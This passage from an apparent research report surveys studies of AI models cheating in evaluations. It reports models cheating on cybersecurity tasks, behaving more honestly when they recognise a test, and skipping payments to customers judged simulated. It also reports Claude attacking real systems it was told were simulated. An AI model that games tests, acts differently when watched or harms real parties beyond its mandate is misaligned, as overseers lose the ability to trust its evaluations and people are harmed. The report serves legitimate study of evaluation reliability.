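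How much less is uncertain, but an experiment on cybersecurity tasks gives some idea. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 tasks with three versions of the instructions. The models cheated 33.0% of the time without a rule against cheating, and 8.5% of the time under the strictest version, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Cheating increased in four models, but that could be chance, because the 1,518 runs included only one attempt per model, task and prompt. Better instructions can therefore prevent most, but not all, cheating in such tests.

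Models may also behave differently because they know they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in a situation designed to tempt it to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line made hardly any difference for Fable 5.1, with rates of 57% and 53%. These results cover a single situation, and peralice calls them very tentative. If they hold more generally, models like Fable 5.2 will look more honest in tests they recognise than they are in real use.

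In the vending simulations, awareness seems to have had the opposite effect. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were only part of a simulation. An agent that cheats simulated customers for this reason might treat real ones fairly, in which case the simulations exaggerate the danger. But it might also mistake a real shop for a simulation and cheat real customers. Something similar happened in the four cybersecurity incidents, when Claude attacked real systems that its instructions had wrongly described as simulated.

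Evaluation awareness appears to be influencing models more. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos 5.2 recognised a test and let this affect an important choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 32% for Opus 5. The post criticises Anthropic for saying little about whether this made the model behave better or worse. Andon Labs could measure this for vending agents by running the same simulated year with and without obvious signs of a test, and telling the agent to obey the law in half of the runs.
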